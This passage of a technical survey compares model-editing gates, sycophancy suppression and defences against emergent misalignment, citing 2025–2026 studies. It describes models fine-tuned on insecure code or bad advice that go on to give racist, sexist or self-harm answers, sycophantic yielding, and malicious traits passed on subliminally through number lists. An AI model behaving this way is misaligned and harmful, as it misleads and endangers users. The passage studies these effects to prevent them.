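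The overall misfire rate therefore depends on the mix of test inputs. At the fact-checking misfire rates, the gate would misfire on 1.0% of out-of-scope inputs if one in 100 were hard, and on 3.6% if one in ten were. The overall rate also rises with the number of stored edits. If each edit independently misfired on 0.02% of unrelated inputs, five edits would together misfire on 0.1% of them, and 1,000 edits on 18%.

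### Similar words, different facts

Gates that compare internal vectors rely on inputs with the same meaning having vectors that are close together. Rizwan and colleagues found that shared wording often affects closeness more than shared meaning does. For example, if the edit prompt is "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", then "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" has the same meaning, while "The twin city of Portsmouth is" concerns a different city but repeats nearly all the words. In many such cases, the prompt with similar wording is closer to the edit prompt than the one with the same meaning.

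Rizwan and colleagues tested 500 CounterFact cases and found that this happened in 46% of them for T5-small, 11% for Llama-2-7B and 10% for GPT2-XL. No acceptance radius can work in those cases, because any radius large enough to include the rewording also includes the look-alike. The figures come from each model's second layer, which they chose because the bias is weak there. The bias grew again in the middle layers.

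A gate with a small radius excludes look-alike prompts, but it also misses rewordings of the edited prompt. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-2-7B, GRACE left 99.7% of look-alike prompts unchanged but gave the new answer on only 0.2% of rewordings. GRACE can also apply edits too broadly. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to T5-small, it handled 99.3% of rewordings but left only 73.0% of unrelated questions unchanged. For GPT2-XL on the same data, it handled 1.0% of rewordings and left 100% of unrelated questions unchanged.

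When a gate misses a reworded input, the fault remains but nothing new breaks. GRACE's near-perfect locality on CounterFact is therefore weak evidence of how well its gate recognises meaning, since a gate that never fired would score 100% on locality.

PENME trains a small network to rearrange the prompt vectors before the gate compares them. For a pair at distance $d$, the training loss is $\tfrac12d^2$ if the two prompts mean the same and $\tfrac12\max(0,m-d)^2$ if they don't. This pulls rewordings together and pushes look-alikes, which have similar wording but different meanings, at least $m$ apart. The share of cases in which a look-alike was closer to the edited prompt than a rewording was fell to 6.4% for T5-small, 2.8% for GPT2-XL and zero for Llama-2-7B.

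On Llama-2-7B, PENME then gave the new answer on 90.6% of rewordings and left 86.9% of look-alikes unchanged. Its gate therefore fired wrongly on about one look-alike in eight, compared with one in 300 for GRACE. This can happen even with perfect separation within each edit, because a prompt can fall within the radius of another edit and because each edit has only one radius for all its rewordings. Rizwan and colleagues also ran SERAC on this test, where it left 37.2% of look-alikes unchanged. SERAC's gate was 96.7% accurate on Mitchell and colleagues' hard negatives, so a gate's error rate on one dataset may not hold on another.

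### How the designs compare in 2026

Fang and colleagues ran GRACE and WISE alongside AlphaEdit, which changes the weights, and their own method, HoReN. HoReN keeps GRACE's lookup table but changes how the gate compares vectors. It averages the vectors of the last 60% or so of the prompt's tokens and scales the result to length 1, so that only its direction counts. It then moves this query $q$ slightly towards the stored keys:

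$$q\leftarrow\text{normalise}\big(0.9\,q+0.1\,\bar k\big)$$

Here $\bar k$ is an average of the keys, weighted towards those closest to $q$ and also scaled to length 1. If the cosine between the moved query and the best key exceeds a threshold, HoReN adds that key's correction to the layer's output.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on ZsRE, whose locality questions have nothing to do with the edits:

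| Method | 100 edits: reliability | Generality | Locality | 10,000 edits: reliability | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 100% | 6% | 100% | 99% | 6% | 100% |
| WISE | 83% | 79% | 100% | 37% | 36% | 98% |
| AlphaEdit | 98% | 90% | 88% | 21% | 17% | 2% |
| HoReN | 99% | 88% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 96% |

After 100 edits, all three gated methods (WISE, GRACE and HoReN) left almost all unrelated answers unchanged. WISE writes every edit into the same side memory, so new edits can disturb old ones, and it became less reliable at producing the corrected answers as edits accumulated. GRACE and HoReN store each correction separately and lost almost no reliability.

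In a test with 1,000 edits, using direction alone raised generality from 7% to 33%, and the small move towards the keys raised it to 93%. The move has to stay small because repeating it also draws unrelated questions towards the stored edits. Locality was about 95% after two moves, 60% after four, and close to 7% after eight or more.

With one stored edit, the move is no longer selective, because there is only one key to average and every query, related or not, moves towards it. At the threshold of 0.85 used with this model, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold to about 0.82. Fang and colleagues report a benefit starting at 100 edits, but they did not test the method with only a few edits.

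HoReN barely changed the output on unrelated ZsRE questions, but it changed about a third of the output on WikiBigEdit, a dataset whose locality questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts. Its locality there was 68% after 500 edits and 63% after 3,000. AlphaEdit did far worse, at 27% and 17%.

Fang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, mostly with published settings, and tuned HoReN's threshold for each model. They scored each answer only up to the length of the correct one, which hides any wrong text after that point. Such text was the main reason GRACE did so badly in the realistic test described earlier.

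### Setting the threshold by counting lost answers

Most of these gates use a threshold that suits the classifier or the benchmark. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* instead sets the threshold to limit how many correct answers are lost. A training loss can enforce such a limit only approximately, but a threshold can enforce it exactly on the cases the developer uses to set it.

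The study, a preprint by a single author, concerns multiple-choice questions about pictures. Some are unanswerable because the right option is missing, the options don't fit the question or the picture doesn't match. The correct response to these is "none of the above". The original model is Qwen2.5-VL-3B after fine-tuning on 677 answerable questions. The method, ReFrain, freezes it and adds the ability to decline in three steps:

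1. Train a linear classifier on the original model's logits for the first token of its answer, using 1,354 answerable and unanswerable examples. A low score means that the question looks unanswerable.
2. Run the original model on 2,406 separate answerable questions. Choose the highest threshold at which the share of questions with a lost right answer stays within a budget.
3. For a new question that scores below the threshold, replace the model's answer with "none of the above". Leave every other answer alone.

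The gate can only replace an answer with "none of the above", so on answerable questions it can lose right answers but not correct wrong ones. Raising the threshold makes the gate fire more often, so the number of right answers lost and the number of unanswerable questions caught can rise but not fall. If the budget allows no losses, the threshold can be no higher than the lowest score among the calibration questions that the model got right.

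The original model correctly answered 87.22% of 5,626 other answerable questions. The table compares ReFrain with two methods that train the model further. EmbLoRA, part of CLIP-UP, also gives the model a signal about how well the picture and text match.

| Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
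| Original model | 54.63% | | | |
| ReFrain, zero budget | 61.94% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 74.05% | 8 | 0 | −0.14 |
| Same classifier, default threshold | 92.16% | 298 | 0 | −5.30 |
| EmbLoRA | 64.65% | 62 | 41 | −0.37 |
| Ordinary training to decline | 87.47% | 140 | 33 | −1.90 |

With the same classifier and frozen model, the system declined far more of the unanswerable questions at the default threshold, but it also lost 298 right answers. With EmbLoRA, 62 right answers were lost and 41 wrong ones were corrected, so accuracy fell by only 0.37 points.

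Training also damaged recently learned answers the most. The earlier fine-tuning had corrected 57 answers, and EmbLoRA lost 17 of these (30%), compared with 0.9% of the answers that had been right all along. Ordinary training lost 34 of the 57. The corrected questions may simply be harder, but someone who makes corrections in stages should retest the earlier ones.

Changing the threshold can't compensate for a poor score. In the study, a replacement classifier based on how well the picture matched the text lost 1,162 right answers at its default threshold. With the 0.5% budget it lost 8, the same as ReFrain, but it declined 56.59% of unanswerable questions, only two points more than the model did with no gate.

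#### What the zero budget guarantees

The study groups questions that share pictures into clusters and uses 183 clusters to set the threshold. In each cluster, it finds the lowest score among the questions that the original model got right. The threshold is at or below all 183 of these minimums, so the gate can break a right answer in a new cluster only if that cluster's minimum is lower than all 183.

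Suppose the new cluster is *exchangeable* with the calibration clusters, meaning that all orderings of the 184 are equally likely, as they would be if someone had drawn them at random from the same source. Then each is equally likely to have the lowest minimum. With $K$ calibration clusters,

$$P(\text{any right answer lost in a new cluster})\le\frac{1}{K+1}$$

For $K=183$ this is 1/184, or about 0.54%.

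The bound holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set could give a worse threshold. If the clusters are also independent, the chance of a loss in a new cluster is at most 1.62% with 95% confidence, close to the rule-of-three bound for 183 clean cases.

The bound applies to one new cluster at a time. Across the 416 clusters in the evaluation set, it allows an expected total of up to 2.26 clusters with a loss, and up to a 69% chance of at least one. Losing nothing on 5,626 questions was better than the bound guarantees. When the study applied the same procedure to two models without the earlier fine-tuning, the zero-budget gates lost 2 and 4 answers. The bound also does not cover larger budgets. At a nominal 1%, the gate lost 1.24% on the evaluation set.

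It also assumes that nobody used the calibration or evaluation clusters to design the gate, but the author had used both while developing the method. A cleaner test used 228 groups of questions about science diagrams, with everything frozen beforehand. The original model gave 836 right answers, and ReFrain lost none of them at either budget. It raised correct abstention from 21.69% to 41.79% with the zero budget and to 66.05% with the larger one. The diagrams come from a different source, so exchangeability doesn't hold and the result is purely empirical.

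EmbLoRA lost 7 right answers on the diagrams but corrected 13 wrong ones, so its accuracy rose. ReFrain can't raise accuracy this way because it can't correct a wrong answer to an answerable question. Ordinary training declined more of the unanswerable questions (70.96%), lost 4 right answers and corrected 5 wrong ones. Someone who cares about the total number of right answers could reasonably prefer either EmbLoRA or ordinary training to ReFrain. The comparison used only one training run per method, and the author mentions an unreported test in which varying the prompt reduced ReFrain's gain.

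### What a gate costs

Memory is rarely an obstacle for a few edits. HoReN stores about 4 million numbers for 1,000 corrections to Llama-3.1-8B, or roughly 8 million including the keys, so five edits need about 40,000. WISE needs 59 million numbers however few edits it stores. SERAC's edits take up about 3 kilobytes each, but its two extra networks raised memory use from 0.44 to 1.18 gigabytes for a small original model.

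The delay a gate adds depends on its design. After 1,000 edits, a query took about 100 milliseconds with GRACE or HoReN and 30 with AlphaEdit, which has no gate. SERAC's fast classifier added 5 milliseconds to a question that took 87, while its more accurate classifier increased the time per claim from 7 to 19 milliseconds.

Data about an edit's scope is harder to get. SERAC needs training on many other edits, although the trained gate then works with other original models. PENME also needs rewordings and look-alikes. Rizwan and colleagues trained PENME's network on 2,000 CounterFact edits and then used it unchanged for ZsRE edits to Llama-2-7B. Locality was 71.6%, compared with 98.7% after training on the ZsRE edits themselves, and success on rewordings was 79.2%, compared with 96.6%.

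With five edit examples, a developer could use stored keys and set the threshold as ReFrain does. They would run the original model on a set of out-of-scope questions, keep those it gets right, and give all five keys the same acceptance radius, just small enough to exclude those questions. If 20 such questions were exchangeable with users' questions, the chance of breaking the next right answer would be at most 1/21, or about 5%. If each key had its own radius, the limit would be 5/21, or about 24%, because a question could fall within any of the five. Adding hard negatives can only shrink the shared radius, so it doesn't weaken the bound. But if a hard negative lies closer to one of the keys than the rewordings do to theirs, the gate will miss those rewordings. None of these studies tested this combination, and ReFrain used thousands of labelled questions.

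For a wider behaviour, it is difficult to find a boundary for the gate to follow. SERAC could change a chatbot's opinion on one topic with no measured change on others, because the topic marks the boundary. Unnecessary refusals have no such marker, so a gate for them would have to tell harmless requests that sound dangerous from requests that are dangerous, which is the judgement the original model got wrong.

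## Why can a narrow correction change behaviour far from its target?

A model may produce a bad habit and a good one in much the same way, so a correction aimed at the first can damage the second. For example, a developer might train a sycophantic model to keep its correct answers when users object. The same training can make the model less likely to change an answer when a user offers good evidence that it is wrong.

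*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model changes its answer during a conversation. In *unsupported yielding*, which should be rare, the model starts with the right answer and switches to a wrong one because the user suggests it and asks "Are you sure?" In *rational updating*, which should be common, the model starts with a wrong answer and switches to the right one after reading a reference note that supports it.

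The tests covered four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with questions on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), obscure facts (PopQA), fact-checking (EX-FEVER) and algebra (AQuA). Before any correction, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its initially correct answers and revised 60.7% of its initially wrong ones. Qwen3-8B gave up only 17.1% and revised 53.7%. All four models revised wrong answers less often, by 7 to 15 percentage points, when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion.

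The main correction used DPO, which trains a model to prefer one response over another. The *anti-pressure* pairs taught the model to keep a correct answer when the user pushed back. Each model had between 233 and 1,006 of these pairs. A second set taught it to update on evidence, and *joint* training used both sets. The table shows the changes for Llama-3.1-8B on held-out questions, in percentage points.

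| Dataset | Training | Yielding (should fall) | Updating on a note (should rise) | Updating on the user's own claim (should rise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | Anti-pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| | Joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | Anti-pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| | Joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| Fact-checking | Anti-pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| | Joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
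| Algebra | Anti-pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| | Joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

On fact-checking, the anti-pressure training prevented more good updates than bad ones. It did no such harm on obscure facts, so the damage isn't inevitable. Across the two Llama models and Gemma-3-4B, the training reduced yielding in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, but at least one updating score fell in 9 of them. It failed with Qwen3-8B, where yielding rose by 4.5 to 17.4 points on all four datasets, although Qwen had the most training pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone gave similar results, and updating fell in 9 of the 13 cases where yielding fell.

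These counts include every decline, however small, so they make the trade-off look more uniform than it is. The fall of 3.0 points on misconceptions amounts to only about two questions. Each rate also covers the questions that the model first got right or wrong, and training changes which questions those are. The losses of around 50 points are too large for either problem to explain.

In the joint training, the updating pairs worked as hard negatives. Like the anti-pressure pairs, they include a second message that gives the model a reason to reconsider, but the correct response is the opposite. Adding them removed the damage on fact-checking and kept most of the benefit. However, in 7 of 16 combinations, one score still got worse while another improved.

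#### Shared components and a tentative repair

To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues looked for the neurons that contributed most to each kind of answer change, yielding and updating. Depending on the model and dataset, 38% to 90% of the top 50 neurons for yielding were also in the top 50 for updating, compared with less than 0.03% expected by chance. They also measured the average direction in which each kind of message moved the model's internal state. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

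If the cosine is 0.6, pushing the internal state one unit away from yielding also pushes it 0.6 units away from updating. This is the same interference as between two overlapping inputs in the two-weight model. Part of the overlap may come from how the measurements were made. Both compare a conversation that has a second message with one that has none, so both would include any general effect of receiving a second message.

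The proposed repair is a form of *steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal state while it answers, without changing its weights. Before steering, Ma and colleagues remove from each direction the part that lies along the other. If the cosine between the yielding and updating directions is 0.6, a unit push along the cleaned yielding direction has no effect along the updating direction and keeps 80% of its effect on yielding.

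They tested this repair only on TruthfulQA. A setting counted as selective if yielding didn't rise and both updating scores improved. The repair raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10 out of 36. In the best one for Llama-3.1-8B, yielding fell by 9.4 points and the updating scores rose by 4.5 and 1.5. With 120 test questions, that works out at five fewer bad changes, plus three more good changes on one updating score and one more on the other. They picked the best settings after seeing the results, and they call the work preliminary. For now, there is better evidence for adding examples of the behaviour to keep than for orthogonal steering.

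### Emergent misalignment

Accepting evidence is at least closely related to resisting pressure, but training on a narrow set of bad answers can change behaviour that has no obvious connection with them. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model acts against what its developers and users want, for instance by giving harmful advice.

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, as Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues recount in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned models to answer harmless coding requests with code containing hidden security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to express racist and sexist views and suggest self-harm when asked everyday questions. The effect was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o. Later studies produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion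 parameters, and using training data as innocuous as unpopular tastes in art and music.

A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers still gives mostly acceptable ones. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on separate sets of 5,400 bad answers and tested it with eight open-ended questions, each in three formats. Another language model judged 0.08% of the answers misaligned before fine-tuning. That share rose to 4% after training on insecure code, and to 20–26% after training on bad legal, medical or security advice.

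A developer who corrects a fault normally trains on good answers, which are much safer. After training on good answers to the same kinds of request, the misaligned share was between 0% and 1.3%. Good examples still did some harm. Training on secure code raised the share of incoherent answers to the general questions from 1% to 11%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained models on real chemistry answers from Stack Exchange and found some broad misalignment even with the highest-voted answers, though the lowest-voted answers caused more.

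#### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

Giving bad answers everywhere fits the training data as well as giving them only in the trained domain, so the data don't determine which behaviour the model learns. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that training favours the broad solution because it is easier to reach. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary of that work, the broad solution needs a smaller change in the weights and is more stable.

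In the two-weight model, too, the edit that also changed the output for $(0.6,0.8)$ moved the weights less than the edit that preserved it. Preserving the output for an overlapping input requires an extra weight change, and the loss on the edit example provides no gradient towards that change.

Soligo and colleagues suppressed the broad misbehaviour with a KL penalty, but it returned after a little further training without the penalty. A developer therefore can't assume that a correction kept narrow in this way will stay narrow if the model is later fine-tuned for something else.

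Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by changing only how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules, and compared runs that fitted the data equally well or better. None was clearly better aligned on other questions. This is consistent with the idea that the broad solution is hard to avoid, though they tested only one model, one dataset and one kind of change to the training. In most of their experiments, misalignment also increased as training loss fell. Stopping early should therefore limit the damage, but the model would also learn less.

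All of this evidence comes from training on more than a handful of examples. The insecure-code dataset has 6,000, and most of the later studies use datasets of about the same size. Training on five bad answers might have a smaller effect of the same kind, or no measurable effect. The results matter for small edits mainly because they show that training can produce a broad change even when a narrow one would fit the examples just as well.

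### Doubts about how robust and how surprising it is

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5-14B and then trained the model on bad and good financial advice in turn. At first, about 40 good examples restored the model's behaviour, and further training on bad advice did not bring the misalignment back. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the repaired model again.

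The study also tested a proposed internal sign of emergent misalignment, a sudden turn in the direction the LoRA weights are moving. This sign did not consistently coincide with bad behaviour. Since the study covers one model and mainly one dataset, and did find misalignment, it casts more doubt on the quick cure and the warning sign than on emergent misalignment itself. When a repair made with few examples appears to work, some superficial feature that those examples share, such as their length, may have produced the improvement.

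Rao and colleagues also tested the model on StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment. The model had become worse at answering harmless questions, but its responses to harmful ones had hardly changed. A developer who ran only StrongREJECT would have missed the damage.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that emergent misalignment is real but is ordinary generalisation, strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. As part of their evidence, they rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same. Such changes of format reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

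There is also evidence against the claim that different bad datasets all push a model in one common "misalignment direction". In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while for bad medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

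### Defences during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared several ways to stop a narrow dataset from causing broad damage. Their *KL penalty* has the usual form, but they compute it on the fine-tuning data rather than on separate preservation text. *Interleaving* mixes ordinary instructions and good answers into the training data. They added 5% extra, or about 270 examples.

*Preventive steering* adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal state throughout training and removes it afterwards. This direction comes from comparing the model's internal state under an evil system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) with its state under a helpful one. Because the added direction already pushes the model towards bad answers, the weights don't have to change as much to produce them. *Inoculation prompting* applies the same idea with a prompt, which tells the model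 during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant.

They also improved on random interleaving. For each ordinary example $d$, they compare the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, $\bar L_{\text{mis}}$, with that of the aligned model, $L_{\text{al}}$:

$$s(d)=\frac{\bar L_{\text{mis}}(d)-L_{\text{al}}(d)}{L_{\text{al}}(d)+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps examples with an unusually low loss from dominating. An answer scores high when the aligned model is likely to give it and the misaligned models are not, so training on it should work against the unwanted change. Many of the top examples were refusals, and training on them made the model's other answers less coherent, so the researchers filtered them out.

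In the table below, the first two columns of figures give Qwen2.5-7B's average results over the four bad datasets. The second column shows whether the model still learned what those datasets taught. The other columns show results on harmless tasks, which test whether the defence obstructs learning.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained domain | Algebra with swapped symbols | Questions in Faroese | School mathematics, reinforcement learning |
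|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 38.2% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 38.5% | 40.3% | |
| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 39.2% | 48.8% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 91.0% |

The KL penalty kept the model from learning algebra in which the symbols had exchanged meanings, so that a plus sign might stand for another operation. The model learned algebra with the ordinary meanings as well as it did without the penalty, but on each of the three harder versions it did no better than before training. This happened because the researchers applied the penalty to the algebra itself, where it penalised the model for giving right answers to which the original model assigns a very low probability. A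 penalty on separate text wouldn't directly penalise those answers, but the researchers did not test one.

The Faroese result shows that unfamiliar material alone isn't the obstacle. The original model answered none of those questions exactly right, yet it learned them slightly better with the KL penalty than without it. Each answer is an extract from a passage the model is given, so the original model probably already gave the right words a reasonable probability.

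Preventive steering reduced misalignment the most but failed badly in reinforcement learning, where the model's mathematics score fell below its initial 66.3%. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, and steering it along the evil direction presumably made those attempts worse. Inoculation prompting protected the 7-billion-parameter model only modestly and worked better on a 32-billion-parameter version. Penalising changes in the model's internal state had almost no effect on misalignment.

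Selected interleaving has the best overall record in this comparison, but it is the researchers' own method, and most of the scores come from a single training run. It improves on random interleaving partly by producing fewer incoherent answers. On average, 13% of its general answers were incoherent, compared with 18% for random interleaving and 1% for the KL penalty.

A developer with five edit examples can't copy the recipe directly, because 5% of five is less than one example. The effect probably depends on how many ordinary examples the model sees, and which ones. To choose them by the same score, the developer would also need models that already show the unwanted side effect.

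### Penalising movement in one direction

A KL penalty resists every change in the outputs it covers, including changes the developer wants. If the developer knows which side effect to prevent, penalising only that change should interfere less with learning. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, tested this using lists of numbers written by a copy of Qwen2.5-7B that had been instructed to be malicious. The researchers filtered out anything with a visible trace of those instructions, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on up to 10,000 of the lists. Although the training data contained only numbers, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions 29.55% of the time.

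Their penalty works in four steps:

1. Write a set of questions, each with some answers that express the trait and some that don't.
2. Measure the original model's log-probabilities for these answers under malicious and neutral system prompts. The contrast between the two gives a weight for each answer, and the weights form a vector $w$.
3. During training, measure how far the model has moved along this direction, $\delta=w\cdot(\ell_\theta-\ell_{\theta_0})$, where $\ell_\theta$ and $\ell_{\theta_0}$ hold the current and original log-probabilities.
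4. Add a penalty when $\delta$ leaves a narrow band around zero:

$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\big[\max(0,\delta-\tau)^2+\max(0,-\tau-\delta)^2\big]$$

Within the band from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, training proceeds as usual. The method resembles the hinge penalty on margins, but it protects one average over many questions instead of each answer separately, so the model could still change on individual questions if the changes cancelled out.

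| Training | Misaligned answers | Accuracy on the number task | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 29.55% | 99.87% | |
| Trait-direction penalty | 6.45% | 99.88% | 0.0 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 26.29% | 99.16% | −0.7 |
| KL penalty, weight 1 | 20.06% | 96.36% | −3.5 |
| KL penalty, weight 2 | 9.87% | 91.11% | −8.8 |
| KL penalty, weight 5 | 3.57% | 87.55% | −12.3 |

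The strongest KL penalty left fewer misaligned answers than the trait penalty, but the difference could easily be chance. Each figure is an average of three training runs, with standard deviations of 5.25 points for the trait penalty and 3.19 for the KL penalty. The difference in accuracy is much clearer. Getting the misaligned share below 10% with the KL penalty lowered task accuracy by almost nine points.

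When Liu and colleagues used number lists to pass on a liking for particular animals, the penalty lowered task accuracy by at most 0.14 points on Qwen but by 3.5 to 4.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Without the penalty, only the preference for owls had clearly transferred to Llama. The penalty reduced it from 17.8% of answers to 0.6%.

These results may not carry over to bad advice or insecure code. The direction comes from comparing system prompts, and Li and colleagues report that a model told to be evil behaves differently from an emergently misaligned one. The answers of the model told to be evil are not worst on the prompts closest to any training data. But preventive steering also takes its direction from system prompts, and it reduced misalignment from all four bad datasets.

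The developer must also know the trait in advance. The penalty on malicious answers wouldn't stop a model from becoming less willing to accept evidence. Liu and colleagues list longer training as another open risk, because a model might acquire the behaviour by a route that the direction doesn't measure. They point to BLOCK-EM, which blocks selected internal features. It suppressed misalignment in short training runs, but the behaviour later came back, apparently through other pathways.

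For sycophancy, a developer could measure the updating direction and prevent changes along it while training the model to resist pressure. If the updating and yielding directions have a cosine of 0.6, the training would need to make a change 1.25 times as large to reduce yielding by the same amount. Nobody in these studies has tried this.

### Can the training data reveal side effects in advance?

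Li and colleagues predicted before fine-tuning which prompts would get the worst answers afterwards. They averaged the original model's internal vectors over the training prompts and measured how far each of 822 real user prompts lay from that average. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model rate how evil its answers to the user prompts were. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get worse answers. The correlation was only −0.07 for the original models, so the prompts alone don't explain the pattern.

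By contrast, Jin and Ren found that similarity explained almost none of the forgetting in their experiments. They were trying to forecast the damage to particular documents, whereas Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. Li and colleagues also used the layer of each model that gave the best correlation, and kept only prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way.

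Forecasts for single questions are weaker. Zhang and colleagues used the internal vectors that a prompt produces before fine-tuning to predict the alignment score of its answers afterwards, and the vectors explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. They needed scores from an already fine-tuned model to fit the prediction, so the method is more useful for studying what causes the damage than for predicting the effects of a dataset nobody has trained on yet.

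Neither approach shows whether a new dataset is dangerous at all. Liu and colleagues come closer by scoring each training example for a suspected trait. Their *preference gap* is

$$G(x,y)=\log p(y\,|\,s_{\text{trait}},x)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(y\,|\,s_k,x)$$

where $s_{\text{trait}}$ is a system prompt that asks for the trait and $s_1,\dots,s_K$ are neutral ones. The gap is positive if the response $y$ is more likely from a model with the trait. For lists of numbers, no human reader could see this.

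The malicious model's lists were divided into six groups of 10,000 by the size of the gap per token, and a fresh copy of Qwen was trained on each. The shares of misaligned answers, from the highest-gap group to the lowest, were 36%, 41%, 33%, 13%, 16% and 0%. With Llama, no group led to more than about 5% misaligned answers, and a group's rank made little difference. The gap is therefore useful for sorting data for a model that picks up the trait, but not for predicting whether a given model will pick it up.

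The gap is much less informative when there are only a few edit examples. Liu and colleagues measured how far a single training step on one example moved the model along the trait direction. Across 1,000 examples, the correlation between this movement and the gap was between 0.05 and 0.27. Across ten large groups of examples, measured after 200 steps, it was between 0.77 and 0.85. Each example carries a weak signal that accumulates when the model trains on thousands of them. Large gaps in a set of five examples would be a reason to look more closely, but small ones would offer little reassurance.

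The distance measure may be more practical for a small edit, because it needs only the original model and the edit examples. A developer could rank a large collection of ordinary prompts by their distance from the five examples and put the nearest ones in the control set. This approach extrapolates from datasets a thousand times larger, and an average over five prompts only roughly captures what they have in common. Some of the control set should still be chosen at random, to catch damage to unrelated answers.
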